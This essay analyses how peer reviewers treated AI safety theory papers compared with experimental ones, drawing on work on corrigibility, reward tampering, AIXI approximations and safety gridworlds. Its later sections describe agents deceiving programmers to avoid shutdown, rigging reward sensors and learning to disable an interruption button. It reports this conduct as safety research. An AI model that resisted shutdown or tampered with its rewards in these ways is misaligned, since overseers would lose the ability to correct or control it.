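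Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, examined why reviewers' scores disagreed in 2014. Their model splits each score into a quality that all reviewers perceive, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. These parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so personal opinion accounts for about half of the variation that remains after generosity is removed. The scores of accepted papers did not correlate significantly with their citations over the next seven years, but the scores of rejected papers did. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

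ICLR may be somewhat more consistent. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) estimates the reproducibility of ICLR's 2020 decisions at 66 percent. That estimate does not account for differences between conferences, such as how they match papers to reviewers.

Because of this noise, a single decision on a safety theory paper carries little information. Suppose referees accept 30 percent of safety papers with experiments, and we consider it equally likely that they accept papers without experiments at the same rate or, because of bias, at half that rate. If they reject one paper without experiments, the probability of bias rises from 50 to just 55 percent, because a rejection was likely anyway. If they accept it instead, the probability falls to 33 percent. Ten rejections out of ten would raise it to 87 percent, provided that the papers were otherwise comparable and the decisions independent.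 A standard statistical test would need about 120 submissions of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a bias this large.

Prizes and prominent slots are no more reliable. In 2021 the two committees picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for oral or "spotlight" presentations, and agreed on only three. So the oral presentation that *Inverse Reward Design* received at NIPS in 2017 is weak evidence that the referees preferred that kind of work.

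Noise in reviewing doesn't rule out bias, though. If every committee disliked papers without experiments, two committees would reject the same ones, and this would count as agreement in the consistency experiments. Cortes and Lawrence see a related benefit in inconsistency, because it can stop referees from shutting out one type of paper everywhere. An unusual paper may reach a sympathetic committee, and its authors can keep submitting it. More than a third of the papers that NIPS rejected in 2014 eventually appeared in other high-quality venues, and the publication record doesn't show the earlier rejections.

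## What did referees write about papers of each kind?

Referees' reports are more informative than acceptances because they show which faults the referees cared about, but few reports on safety theory are public. NIPS published reports only on the papers it accepted, so they can't show why other papers were rejected. The most detailed criticism of work on ideal reasoners comes from reviews that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned in 2016 to help it decide whether to fund MIRI. No publication depended on those reviews.

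### The assistance game and inverse reward design

Four referees reviewed the assistance game paper that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sent to NIPS in 2016. Only one complained mainly about the experiments. That referee found the work novel but doubted that the model was useful in practice, especially since the paper had no real data. The same referee wrote that the reduction to a POMDP made small problems solvable, although the paper's experiment didn't use that reduction.

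The other three wrote mostly about the theory and were unimpressed. One called the results quite straightforward and some of the proofs hand-wavy. Another didn't find the theory particularly deep and thought the paper's value depended on how realistic and important the new model was. This referee also complained that the first example came on page six. The last doubted both the novelty and the technical quality, and objected to two proofs.

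One of those was the proof of the reduction, in which the robot simulates the coordinator. The referee saw a contradiction because the coordinator's actions include a decision rule for the human. There needn't be one, since the robot can work out the coordinator's whole instruction and carry out only its own part. Malik and colleagues later built their faster algorithm on the same reduction.

The referees praised the model itself most. The referee who disliked the proofs liked the "general unifying framework", and the one who found the theory shallow thought it could have practical impact. No referee mentioned that the number of decision rules grows exponentially with the number of possible goals.

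Referees received "Inverse Reward Design", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, more warmly in 2017. One of its three referees called the formulation elegant and was pleasantly surprised that the proxy reward could take the place of a set of demonstrations. This referee thought the toy MDPs were suitable as a proof of concept, but said the experiments were the main thing to improve and wanted to see a real-world problem in which a person supplies the reward. The referee also asked for a discussion of the approximations' complexity, which was the only request about the amount of computation in the seven NIPS reports on the two papers.

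A second referee thought the mathematics might be fundamentally confused. The referee expected the usual constant in Bayes' rule, which sums over the candidate true rewards, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were discussing a different constant, Z̃(w), which sums over the proxies that Alice could have written. The referee could not assess the paper as it stood, but suspected that whatever the researchers had programmed for the experiments was probably right. The researchers' reply cleared up the confusion, and the referee revised the score. The referee may have placed some trust in the paper because it had a working program, even while the derivation was in doubt.

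The third referee was satisfied that the method worked on the problems tested, and mainly asked for clarifications, such as what the error bars meant. NIPS accepted both papers without the real data that referees had requested. Toy experiments were therefore enough for acceptance, but we can't tell from the reports whether the papers needed any experiments at all.

### How Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work

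MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, favouring newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Two of four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

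Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five outside reviews and four by advisers. Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) answers 24 passages from these reviews.

The review forms influenced what the reviewers wrote. Outsiders had to judge novelty, technical quality, significance and clarity, and estimate how long someone else would need to get similar results. Advisers had to say whether the work addressed a real obstacle to safe AI. Neither form had a question about experiments.

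### "Inductive Coherence"

"Inductive Coherence", by Garrabrant and colleagues, was a forerunner of logical induction. Its algorithm takes a mathematical statement and a number n, and returns a probability. As n grows, the probability converges, and the probabilities assigned along the way must be consistent with certain logical relations between statements.

The first outside reviewer thought the theorems were correct and the writing clear, but did not find the results particularly interesting, partly because the algorithm takes doubly exponential time in n, which the paper didn't discuss. The second outside reviewer similarly objected that an algorithm that goes through all possible proofs would probably bog down before it produced any reasonable probabilities.

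Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideals of inductive reasoning are uncomputable, so a doubly exponential algorithm is progress mainly because it is computable. This is the standard defence of unbounded analysis, and it does answer the complaint about speed.

It doesn't answer the same reviewer's next objection, that someone who has to act soon will use the probability at a small n and needs to know how close it is to the final value. The reviewer strongly suspected that no program could decide this, and Garrabrant and colleagues later proved something close to that for logical inductors. Soares's comments don't address the point. The reviewer also wanted a comparison with Gold's work on learning in the limit, and noted that Valiant's theory had largely superseded Gold's work.

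An adviser raised the safety version of this objection. The definition allows a program to assign certainty to something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct itself with more time. A program that misses many patterns might be safer if it estimated its own uncertainty accurately. The adviser preferred research on real systems, and gave the example of Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that systematically overestimates how good its situation is. Researchers had found a correction that also improved performance. Soares agreed that this was a good kind of research, but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI's help.

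The second outside reviewer had also asked for natural examples in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older ones don't. Soares agreed that the paper should have included some, and gave one. Standard arithmetic has infinitely many axioms of a certain type, and some older methods treat the truth of each as independent of the others. If every axiom has a 99 percent chance of being true, the first hundred are all true with probability 37 percent, the first thousand with probability 0.004 percent, and the whole infinite set with probability zero, so a reasoner using such a method can't work out what follows from arithmetic.

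### The online learning paper

"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, is about predicting the results of long computations. A forecaster can consult a set of experts, but learns each result only after a delay, and the delays can grow without limit. The paper's algorithm eventually matches the best expert if that expert always makes the best prediction possible from the available observations.

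One outside reviewer called the setting far too general and too unrealistic. The other objected more to the assumptions. This reviewer pointed out that if the nth result arrives after about eⁿ steps, nobody can tell which expert to trust. After a million steps, the forecaster would have seen only 13 results. The paper avoids this problem by assuming a perfect expert, which the reviewer considered a very strong assumption that wouldn't hold in practice. The reviewer also found it close to "self-defeating" for a theory about limited computing power to assume unlimited computing power. An adviser similarly said that the paper in effect assumes that whatever predicts short computations well will also predict long ones.

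Neither reviewer thought the results were hard to get. One estimated that a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. The other estimated that a competent graduate student would need a day or two.

That extra month or two was for fixing errors in the proofs. One proof took an inequality that holds for any fixed number and applied it to a random one. A die has a one in six chance of landing on a number picked before the roll, but a number picked after the roll can always be chosen to match. The reviewer said that the paper had not established its main result, but suspected that the proof could be repaired and suggested how. Soares conceded that it was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications.

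The same reviewer listed nine related works, complained that the paper misdescribed one of them, and asked why it didn't use the simplest method, which weights each expert by its past record. Soares had the stronger argument on the last point, because the paper already contained a counterexample. One flip of a fair coin decides every outcome in a batch, the forecaster sees none of the outcomes until the batch ends, and the batches keep getting longer. After a long batch of heads, the expert who always predicts heads has an excellent record, so the simple method relies on that expert for the next batch, even though the chance of heads is again 50 percent.

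Soares agreed with almost everything in the second outside review, including that the algorithm was easy to find. He defended the general setting, saying that MIRI wanted a method that could handle every computation at once and learn to predict the predictable ones. He found neither paper compelling alone. One showed how to respect logical relations and the other how to learn patterns, such as the frequency of digits in π, but the simplest methods for doing these conflicted. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

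### The theorem-prover paper

The third paper, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, came with a working software prototype and had already appeared at ITP in 2015. It addresses the problem of tiling agents for programs that check a proof of safety before replacing themselves with a new version. Each extra layer of checking needs a stronger assumption. The prototype automatically proves the theorems needed for any chosen number of layers.

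The paper's one outside reviewer called it exceptionally well written and thought that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The main criticism was that nobody had yet used the prototype on an actual self-updating program, and that it apparently lacked a proof checker that could run inside the logic. None of the nine reviews came closer than this to asking for an experiment. Soares agreed with the criticism and said that the follow-up project was going slowly because the theorem prover needed work.

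The two advisers who reviewed it also respected the engineering. One said that many people won't take such ideas seriously until someone implements them. But both doubted that practical AI systems would reason by proving theorems. One rated the work about as promising as other safety research, and the other less promising than usual. Soares agreed that advanced AI would rely on heuristics, but argued that a heuristic probably won't work well if it approximates a method that wouldn't work.

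The paper with an implementation did best on technical merit but little better than the others on relevance. This fits the acceptance hypothesis only loosely. It was also the hardest of the three papers to write, and its outside reviewer judged it by the standards of formal verification, not machine learning.

### What Soares expected

Before the reviews began, Soares had estimated the chances of each verdict from the outside reviewers:

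| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither reviewer impressed |
| Online learning | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both critical |
| Theorem prover | 25% | 65% | 10% | The reviewer was impressed |

He was right that the online learning paper would annoy specialists by not using their usual simplifications, but he had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called its result incorrect. He had given the theorem-prover paper only a 10 percent chance of the good review it received. He had given a paper on the grain of truth problem at least a 40 percent chance of a good verdict, but it wasn't among the papers reviewed.

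Soares expected the reviews of "Inductive Coherence" to repeat some earlier reviews from IJCAI. He predicted that most reviewers would call the paper well written and correct, but say they couldn't tell whether the mathematics was hard, what problem it solved or what it was for. This is second-hand evidence of what conference referees thought of such work, and the criticisms he listed did not include running time or missing experiments.

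Yudkowsky had warned against judging the work by its difficulty. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have a simple core, which reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. He thought a hard proof was more likely a sign that MIRI was still confused. The assistance game gives his view some support, since referees also found its theorems easy and researchers are still building on the model. But many useless ideas are simple too, so an easy proof doesn't count in a paper's favour.

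Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though it considered the theorem-prover paper a notable exception. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed the grant at $3.75 million over three years, largely because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction. That theory came with no experiments, and its algorithm is too slow to run. The reviewer was already interested in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance. Still, the review shows that a machine learning expert could admire a result of this kind.

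### Sorting the complaints

The table covers the seven NIPS reports and nine commissioned reviews described so far, and counts how many reviewers of each paper made each type of complaint. "Running time" includes objections to guarantees that hold only in the limit, "experiments" includes requests for examples and case studies, and "difficulty" includes doubts about novelty. Some of the classifications are debatable.

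| Paper | Reviewers | Running time | Experiments | Motivation | Difficulty | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Inverse reward design | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Theorem prover | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Online learning | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The most common complaint, made by 10 of the 16 reviewers, was about motivation, while only four reviewers asked for experiments or examples. This is probably partly because the review forms had direct questions about significance and difficulty.

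The reviews of the two kinds of paper differed most on running time. Five of the six reviewers of the papers on ideal reasoning objected to it, compared with one of the seven NIPS referees. Both papers on ideal reasoning contained an explicit algorithm, but the reviewers wanted an efficient one, or at least some idea of how good the algorithm's answers would be after a realistic amount of computing.

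### Later papers at NIPS and NeurIPS

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which NIPS accepted in 2018, is a pure theory paper at a machine learning conference, unlike any of those five papers. Someone who always picks tea over coffee may prefer tea and choose well, or prefer coffee and choose as badly as possible. The paper proves that behaviour alone can't distinguish such cases, and argues that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help.

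One of NIPS's three referees for that paper objected that it made claims about human behaviour without any experiments in which people performed tasks, and that it offered few solutions. The second referee praised its quality, originality and significance. The third pointed out that a 2017 paper by Everitt and others had already proved much the same impossibility theorem, and that a crucial assumption in the newer paper contained a factor of five apparently chosen to make the proof work. The authors' reply justified the assumption well enough for this referee to raise the score.

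None of the four NeurIPS referees of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a theory paper accepted in 2020, asked for experiments. The paper proves that under certain conditions, an agent whose objective omits some of the things a person values will do unlimited damage to that person's interests. One referee noted that there were no empirical results but did not complain. All four objected to the paper's model. One pointed out that a proposed remedy, keeping everything outside the objective constant, would have a robot cutting back a growing tree to keep it at the same height. Another rejected the premise that AI systems would have general abilities.

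The first referee scored the paper below the acceptance threshold because its assumptions were strong and poorly explained, then raised the score to 7 after the authors planned to simplify the model. The referee welcomed extra near-term examples but did not think NeurIPS should require them, because "long-term safety work should be publishable in Neurips too". The summary of the discussion lists doubts about applicability, transparency and philosophy, but none about evidence.

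Experiments mattered more for *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, which NeurIPS also accepted in 2020. It presents a common framework for learning from demonstrations, corrections, use of an off switch and other kinds of human feedback. One referee counted the lack of empirical evaluation as a weakness, while admitting that a framework arguably can't have one. Another wanted the authors to test the new methods they had suggested, and recommended acceptance after they reported new experiments and analyses in their reply. This is the clearest case in these reports of experiments helping to change a referee's mind. But the final assessment gives other reasons for accepting the paper, namely that the framework helped people compare existing algorithms and that it included a new model of how people choose which kind of feedback to give.

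The strongest support for the acceptance hypothesis comes from a paper with both theory and experiments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals, and tests this in SafeLife, a set of gridworlds in which patterns grow and move by themselves. The first of its five NeurIPS referees called the experiments ground-breaking. Three others thought the theory added little. One of them noted that a theorem meant to show that some penalties are small only bounded them by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. That bound is at least 20 when γ is 0.95 or more. This referee would have been happy to see the theory moved to an appendix.

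NeurIPS's summary for the authors included a suggestion to drop the theory section and use the space for the experiments and related work. The experiments were evidently the paper's main strength. But the referees complained that the theory was unclear and had little to do with the results, so their reports don't show how they would have judged a good theorem without an experiment.

Even simple experiments could satisfy referees. Some worried that *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* tested its method only in gridworlds, and one asked whether the proof covered more complex rewards. The referees agreed to accept the paper after the authors replied. NeurIPS also accepted *AvE*, which is about assisting people without inferring their goals, despite its simplistic test problems. It included a user study and a toy simulation.

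Referees can also affect a paper's theory without leaving a public report. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied a robot that helps a person who is still learning what they like. The assistance game inspired the work, but the paper never mentions it. A later retrospective, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, calls this omission a serious problem and attributes it to an overreaction to ICLR 2018 reviewers.

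## What happened when one safety problem was treated in both forms?

The referees of the assistance game and of "Inductive Coherence" judged papers on different subjects, so it is hard to tell how much each paper's form mattered to them. Papers about the same problem make a fairer comparison, and researchers have returned to at least four problems: shutdown, tampering with rewards, universal agents such as AIXI, and side effects. Only the work on universal agents includes a version that no computer can run. A short program could work through the models in the early papers on shutdown and reward tampering, although those papers look abstract.

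### Shutdown

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to write a utility function for an agent that would let its programmers switch it off. The agent takes one action, sees whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes a second action. The programmers have a utility function for normal work, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

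- shuts down if someone presses the button;
- doesn't try to prevent the press;
- doesn't try to bring it about;
- builds other machines only if they obey the button too;
- otherwise maximises U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent can give up 1 point to deceive them so that they never press it. Honesty is worth 5 + c/2 and deception 9, so the agent deceives them if c is below 8. If it could instead trick them into pressing the button every time without losing any points, it would do so if c is above 10. A reward between 8 and 10 avoids both problems, but if preventing the press takes only 0.1 points, c has to be between 9.8 and 10. The right value also changes with the agent's prospects, for example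 if it wins a lottery.

Soares and colleagues therefore examined "utility indifference", a technique from their co-author Stuart Armstrong. In their version, an agent that took first action a receives U_S plus a correction if someone presses the button:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The agent now expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up anything to change the odds of that. The correction doesn't depend on the second action, so the agent still shuts down when it should.

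This fails in two ways, both because the agent chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. If it is writing software for heavy machinery, it won't spend even one extra second ensuring that the machinery stops when someone presses the button, because the correction cancels any penalty in U_S for machines that keep running.

In the other failure, a coin toss is worth 10 points to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if tails. If the agent only watches the toss, the expected value is 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might do something destructive after bad luck so that the programmers would press it.

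Soares and colleagues had no solution and described the problem as wide open. They ran no experiment, but every set in their model is finite, and the coin example takes a few lines of arithmetic. The off-switch game takes about the same amount, so the two papers don't differ in computability.

The two papers address different questions. Soares and colleagues started with a utility function that might be wrong and looked for a way to make the agent accept correction anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who call their model similar in spirit, gave the robot the same payoff as the human but left it uncertain what that payoff was. This let them prove that the robot has a positive reason to wait, whereas the earlier work had at best made the agent indifferent.

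The 2015 paper had already considered uncertainty about utility and rejected it as a general answer. Its example is an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Carey's later objection to assistance games is similar, since it also concerns a mistake in how the agent interprets people's behaviour.

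*The Off-Switch Game* proved a positive theorem, while *Corrigibility* reported a series of failed attempts at what is arguably a harder problem. Referees might prefer the theorem whatever they thought about algorithms. The papers also came from different groups. Three of *Corrigibility*'s four authors worked at MIRI, while *The Off-Switch Game* came from a Berkeley group that included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Both papers appeared at AAAI workshops, and *The Off-Switch Game* later appeared at IJCAI. *Corrigibility* seems to have stayed a workshop paper, but we can't count that as a rejection because we don't know whether it was submitted to a conference.

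### Reward tampering

An agent that learns from rewards may find it easier to interfere with the reward signal than to do its job, a problem researchers call wireheading. Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the AGI conference. Hutter invented AIXI, but this paper uses a much simpler agent that takes one action and receives one reward.

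The agent treats the reward as evidence about what its principal, the person it works for, wants, but this alone doesn't prevent wireheading. Suppose a chess-playing agent can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1 to its principal and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth +1. It can also rig its sensor to read +1. If it loses and rigs the sensor, the reading will fit only the second hypothesis, so the agent will become certain that losing was worth +1. It therefore expects a value of 1 from this plan and prefers it to the neutral position.

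Everitt and Hutter block the plan with a rule that forbids any action for which two of the agent's predictions disagree. An agent that rigs its sensor is certain to see +1, but it believes from what it knows about the principal that losing should earn +1 only a third of the time. With an unrigged sensor, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position. They prove that an agent under this rule has no incentive to wirehead if its two sets of beliefs agree whenever the sensor works. How to guarantee this agreement in a realistic agent is an open question.

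They also ran a small experiment with 20 states (five situations, each with four sensor settings) and ten possible utility functions. An ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at its maximum. Under most settings, the rule restricted the new agent to states with a working sensor. The theory came with a tractable model, a program with public code and an experiment, but it still appeared at a specialist conference.

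*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies the problem for agents that act repeatedly. The paper adds a corruption function to an ordinary MDP with finitely many states. This function turns the true reward in each state, a number from 0 to 1, into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

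Without some limit on the corruption, no agent can do well in every world. Each world has a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent sees exactly the same readings. The agent therefore behaves identically in both, and over 100 steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100, so an agent that earns 90 in one earns 10 in the other. As a result, no policy's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst policy.

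Agents that treat the reward as evidence can still fail when the number of corrupt states is limited to some q. Everitt and colleagues construct problems with many high-reward states in which such an agent settles permanently on a corrupt state, because it can't tell from its observations which readings are false. They regard the assistance game as a way of building agents that treat the reward as evidence.

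One remedy is to cross-check rewards. A robot that can judge the shower only from inside it depends on a broken sensor, but a robot that can also ask someone in the kitchen has a second source. If at most q places give corrupt reports and the agent can observe each state's reward from more than 2q places (at least three when q is 1), the correct reports outnumber the corrupt ones and a majority vote finds the true reward.

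The other remedy needs no extra information. A quantilising agent, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least some threshold δ, and stays in it. Suppose 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and at least 3.2 percent of states reach a threshold of 0.968. In the worst case, the agent picks a corrupt state worth nothing about 3.2 percent of the time, and otherwise earns at least 0.968. Its average regret is then at most 0.06, while the agents that always choose the state with the highest observed reward can have a regret close to 1.

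Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid with 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Between one and four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles 0.1. They compared the agent with Q-learning over 100 runs of a million steps each. The average true rewards were:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
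|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, and quantilising did much better. But the top row, with one goal, is odd. All three thresholds exclude the empty tiles and admit only the goal and the corrupt tile, so by definition the agent should choose evenly between them and average about 0.45 at every threshold. The same reasoning gives 0.6 for two goals and 0.72 for four, which are close to the actual results. The program may have differed from the agent in the theorem in a way that mattered only with one goal. The theorem's guarantee didn't cover these maps anyway, because it assumes that high rewards are common, and most of the tiles gave a reward of 0.1.

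Few real agents can stay in one state and collect reward forever, so the paper also defines a general quantilising agent that samples from policies. This agent has to estimate the value of every policy, and 25 tiles with five actions already give about 3 × 10¹⁷ deterministic policies. Everitt and colleagues call this agent impractical and leave an efficient version to future work. A procedure that nobody could carry out was still publishable, at least in a paper that also included a simpler agent that ran.

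*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* appeared in IJCAI's track on AI and autonomy rather than its main track, so it isn't a clear example of main-track acceptance. It also isn't a clear contrast with the 2016 paper, since both had finite models and toy experiments. The later paper had a broader impossibility theorem, repeated decisions, and a comparison with an algorithm familiar to reinforcement learning researchers. The two conference papers share only one author, Everitt. The published version of the later paper lists three DeepMind researchers but not Hutter, who was an author of the longer report.

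### AIXI and its runnable descendants

AIXI, a universal agent, is uncomputable. The runnable agents derived from it each have to replace two of its parts, the sum over all programs and the search through all possible futures.

Joel Veness and colleagues presented *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) at AAAI and published a longer version, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), in a journal in 2011. Their agent replaces AIXI's programs with context trees, which predict the next bit of experience from the most recent bits. A tree might use only the last bit if it was a 1, but the last four bits if it was a 0. Smaller trees get more weight, as shorter programs do in AIXI.

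There are about 210 billion such trees with a depth of up to six bits, but the program doesn't have to list them. At each node, it gives half the weight to stopping there and half to looking one bit further back, then combines the results from the bottom up. A full tree of depth six has 127 nodes, so 127 running calculations give the exact average over the 210 billion trees. For planning, the agent samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. It learned to play simple games such as tic-tac-toe.

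The tree-based version is less general than AIXI. A short program can describe a light that flashes every thousandth step, so AIXI would learn to predict it. A tree that uses only the last six bits can learn only that flashes are rare. Increasing the depth helps with this example, but the same problem returns when the interval between flashes is longer.

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (IJCAI 2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter ran approximations of AIXI and several of its variants in gridworlds. Until then, researchers had studied the variants only through theorems about their long-run behaviour. The standard test was a 10 × 10 maze in which one tile gave 100 points with probability 0.75. The agent lost 1 point for each step and 10 for walking into a wall. It could see only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls.

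Even here, the agent couldn't consider every maze, because a 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of tile already has 2³⁶, or about 70 billion, layouts. The agent instead used one of two smaller sets of beliefs. In the first, it knew the whole maze except for the location of the reward tile, which left 100 hypotheses. In the second, it didn't know the layout and learned about each tile separately. The second agent did better, despite knowing less, because it had more reason to explore.

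Planning was the tighter restriction. The agents typically looked six steps ahead and sampled 600 possible futures for each action. At their discount rate of 1 percent per step, the next six steps account for only about 6 percent of the total value of a steady stream of reward, so the agents planned over a much shorter horizon than their objective required.

The maze results reversed one of the theory's rankings. Thompson sampling provably approaches optimal behaviour in the long run in a very wide range of environments, and AIXI doesn't, but the agent based on AIXI usually did better in the maze. If Thompson sampling's current hypothesis puts the reward tile more than six steps away, a planner with a six-step horizon calculates no benefit in going there. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and a ten-step horizon, because Thompson sampling plans with one hypothesis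 at a time and needs less compute.

The theorem covers an agent that plans as far ahead as necessary, so Aslanides and colleagues' result doesn't refute it, but the result does show that the theorem is little help in predicting what the version anyone can run will do. In another test, the theory predicted behaviour better. Agents that seek improbable observations are known to get "hooked on noise", and two such agents stayed beside the reward tile, whose random rewards never became predictable. A third agent sought information about the maze. Once it had located the tile, it had nothing left to learn there and moved away.

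The software was also useful for safety research. *AIXIjs* (2017), the thesis behind the survey, demonstrates wireheading, and Everitt and colleagues ran their corrupted-reward experiments in the same framework.

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein, Hutter and colleagues (2024) approximate only the part of AIXI that makes predictions, known as Solomonoff induction. The ideal predictor makes fewer than N mistakes in total on any endless sequence that an N-bit program generates. The researchers generate random programs, run them, and train neural networks to predict the output. They make this computable by limiting each program's length, running time and output length.

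They prove that as these limits and the amount of data grow without bound, a network that learns its training distribution perfectly would converge to Solomonoff's predictor, though they call the assumptions about the network unrealistic. Because most random programs produce dull output, they sampled from a distribution that made interesting programs 137 times as common, and proved that this preserves the theoretical generality.

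A network can't be checked against the ideal predictions because nobody can compute them, but the optimal predictor is known for simpler sources. On sequences generated by random context trees, the largest networks matched a predictor based on the tree-averaging method that Veness and colleagues had used. Larger networks did better, and large ones trained on the output of random programs transferred some of what they had learned to other tasks. However, a trained network has no guaranteed limit of N mistakes, and it doesn't choose actions. ICML accepted the paper in 2024, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies the robustness of such learned predictors.

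In these three lines of work, AAAI, IJCAI and ICML each accepted a runnable version of the theory, which fits the acceptance hypothesis but may have other explanations. The people who wrote the runnable versions also published theory that doesn't run. Leike and Hutter published a paper on the flaws of universal priors at COLT in 2015 and, with others, the theorem about Thompson sampling at UAI in 2016. Both venues are relatively open to theory, so the researchers may have sent each paper where it was most likely to do well. The runnable versions are also only loosely about safety, so referees could value them as general learning methods without caring about the problems that lead safety researchers to study AIXI.

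### Gridworlds and side effects

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) is a good place to check whether experiments are enough for acceptance. The DeepMind team built small environments for eight safety problems, released the code, and trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow. Each environment has a reward that the agent sees and a performance score that it doesn't. In four of the problems the two differ, so an agent can earn a high reward while behaving badly.

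In the side-effects environment, a box blocks the direct route to the goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the environments, pushing the box into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it, earns a reward of 45 but a performance score of 35. A slightly longer route that pushes the box sideways earns 43 on both measures. A2C and Rainbow both learned to ignore what happened to the box.

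The shutdown problem also appears in another environment. The agent must cross a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing it for the rest of the episode, unless it first takes a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. The detour earns 38 points, and the direct route earns 42 if the agent isn't interrupted. An interrupted agent loses a point for each of the episode's 100 steps, so the direct route averages about (42 − 100)/2 = −29. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow didn't, in line with an earlier theorem about algorithms of its type. However, this result required a small change to the program so that Rainbow learned from the action that actually happened during an interruption instead of the one it had chosen.

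Leike and colleagues wanted to make the discussion of safety problems more concrete, and they succeeded. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists their environments among the field's benchmarks, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses text versions of them to test language models. Yet their paper seems to have remained a preprint. It had code, experiments and eight authors from a leading laboratory, so a lack of these can't be the reason. But it may never have been submitted, and it contributed a set of problems without solutions rather than a new algorithm.

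Solutions to the side-effects problem followed. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation, which they published in 2020 at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics. The agent has its main reward R and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal i, it learns Qᵢ(s, a), the value it could still attain for that goal after taking action a in state s. It then maximises

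R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

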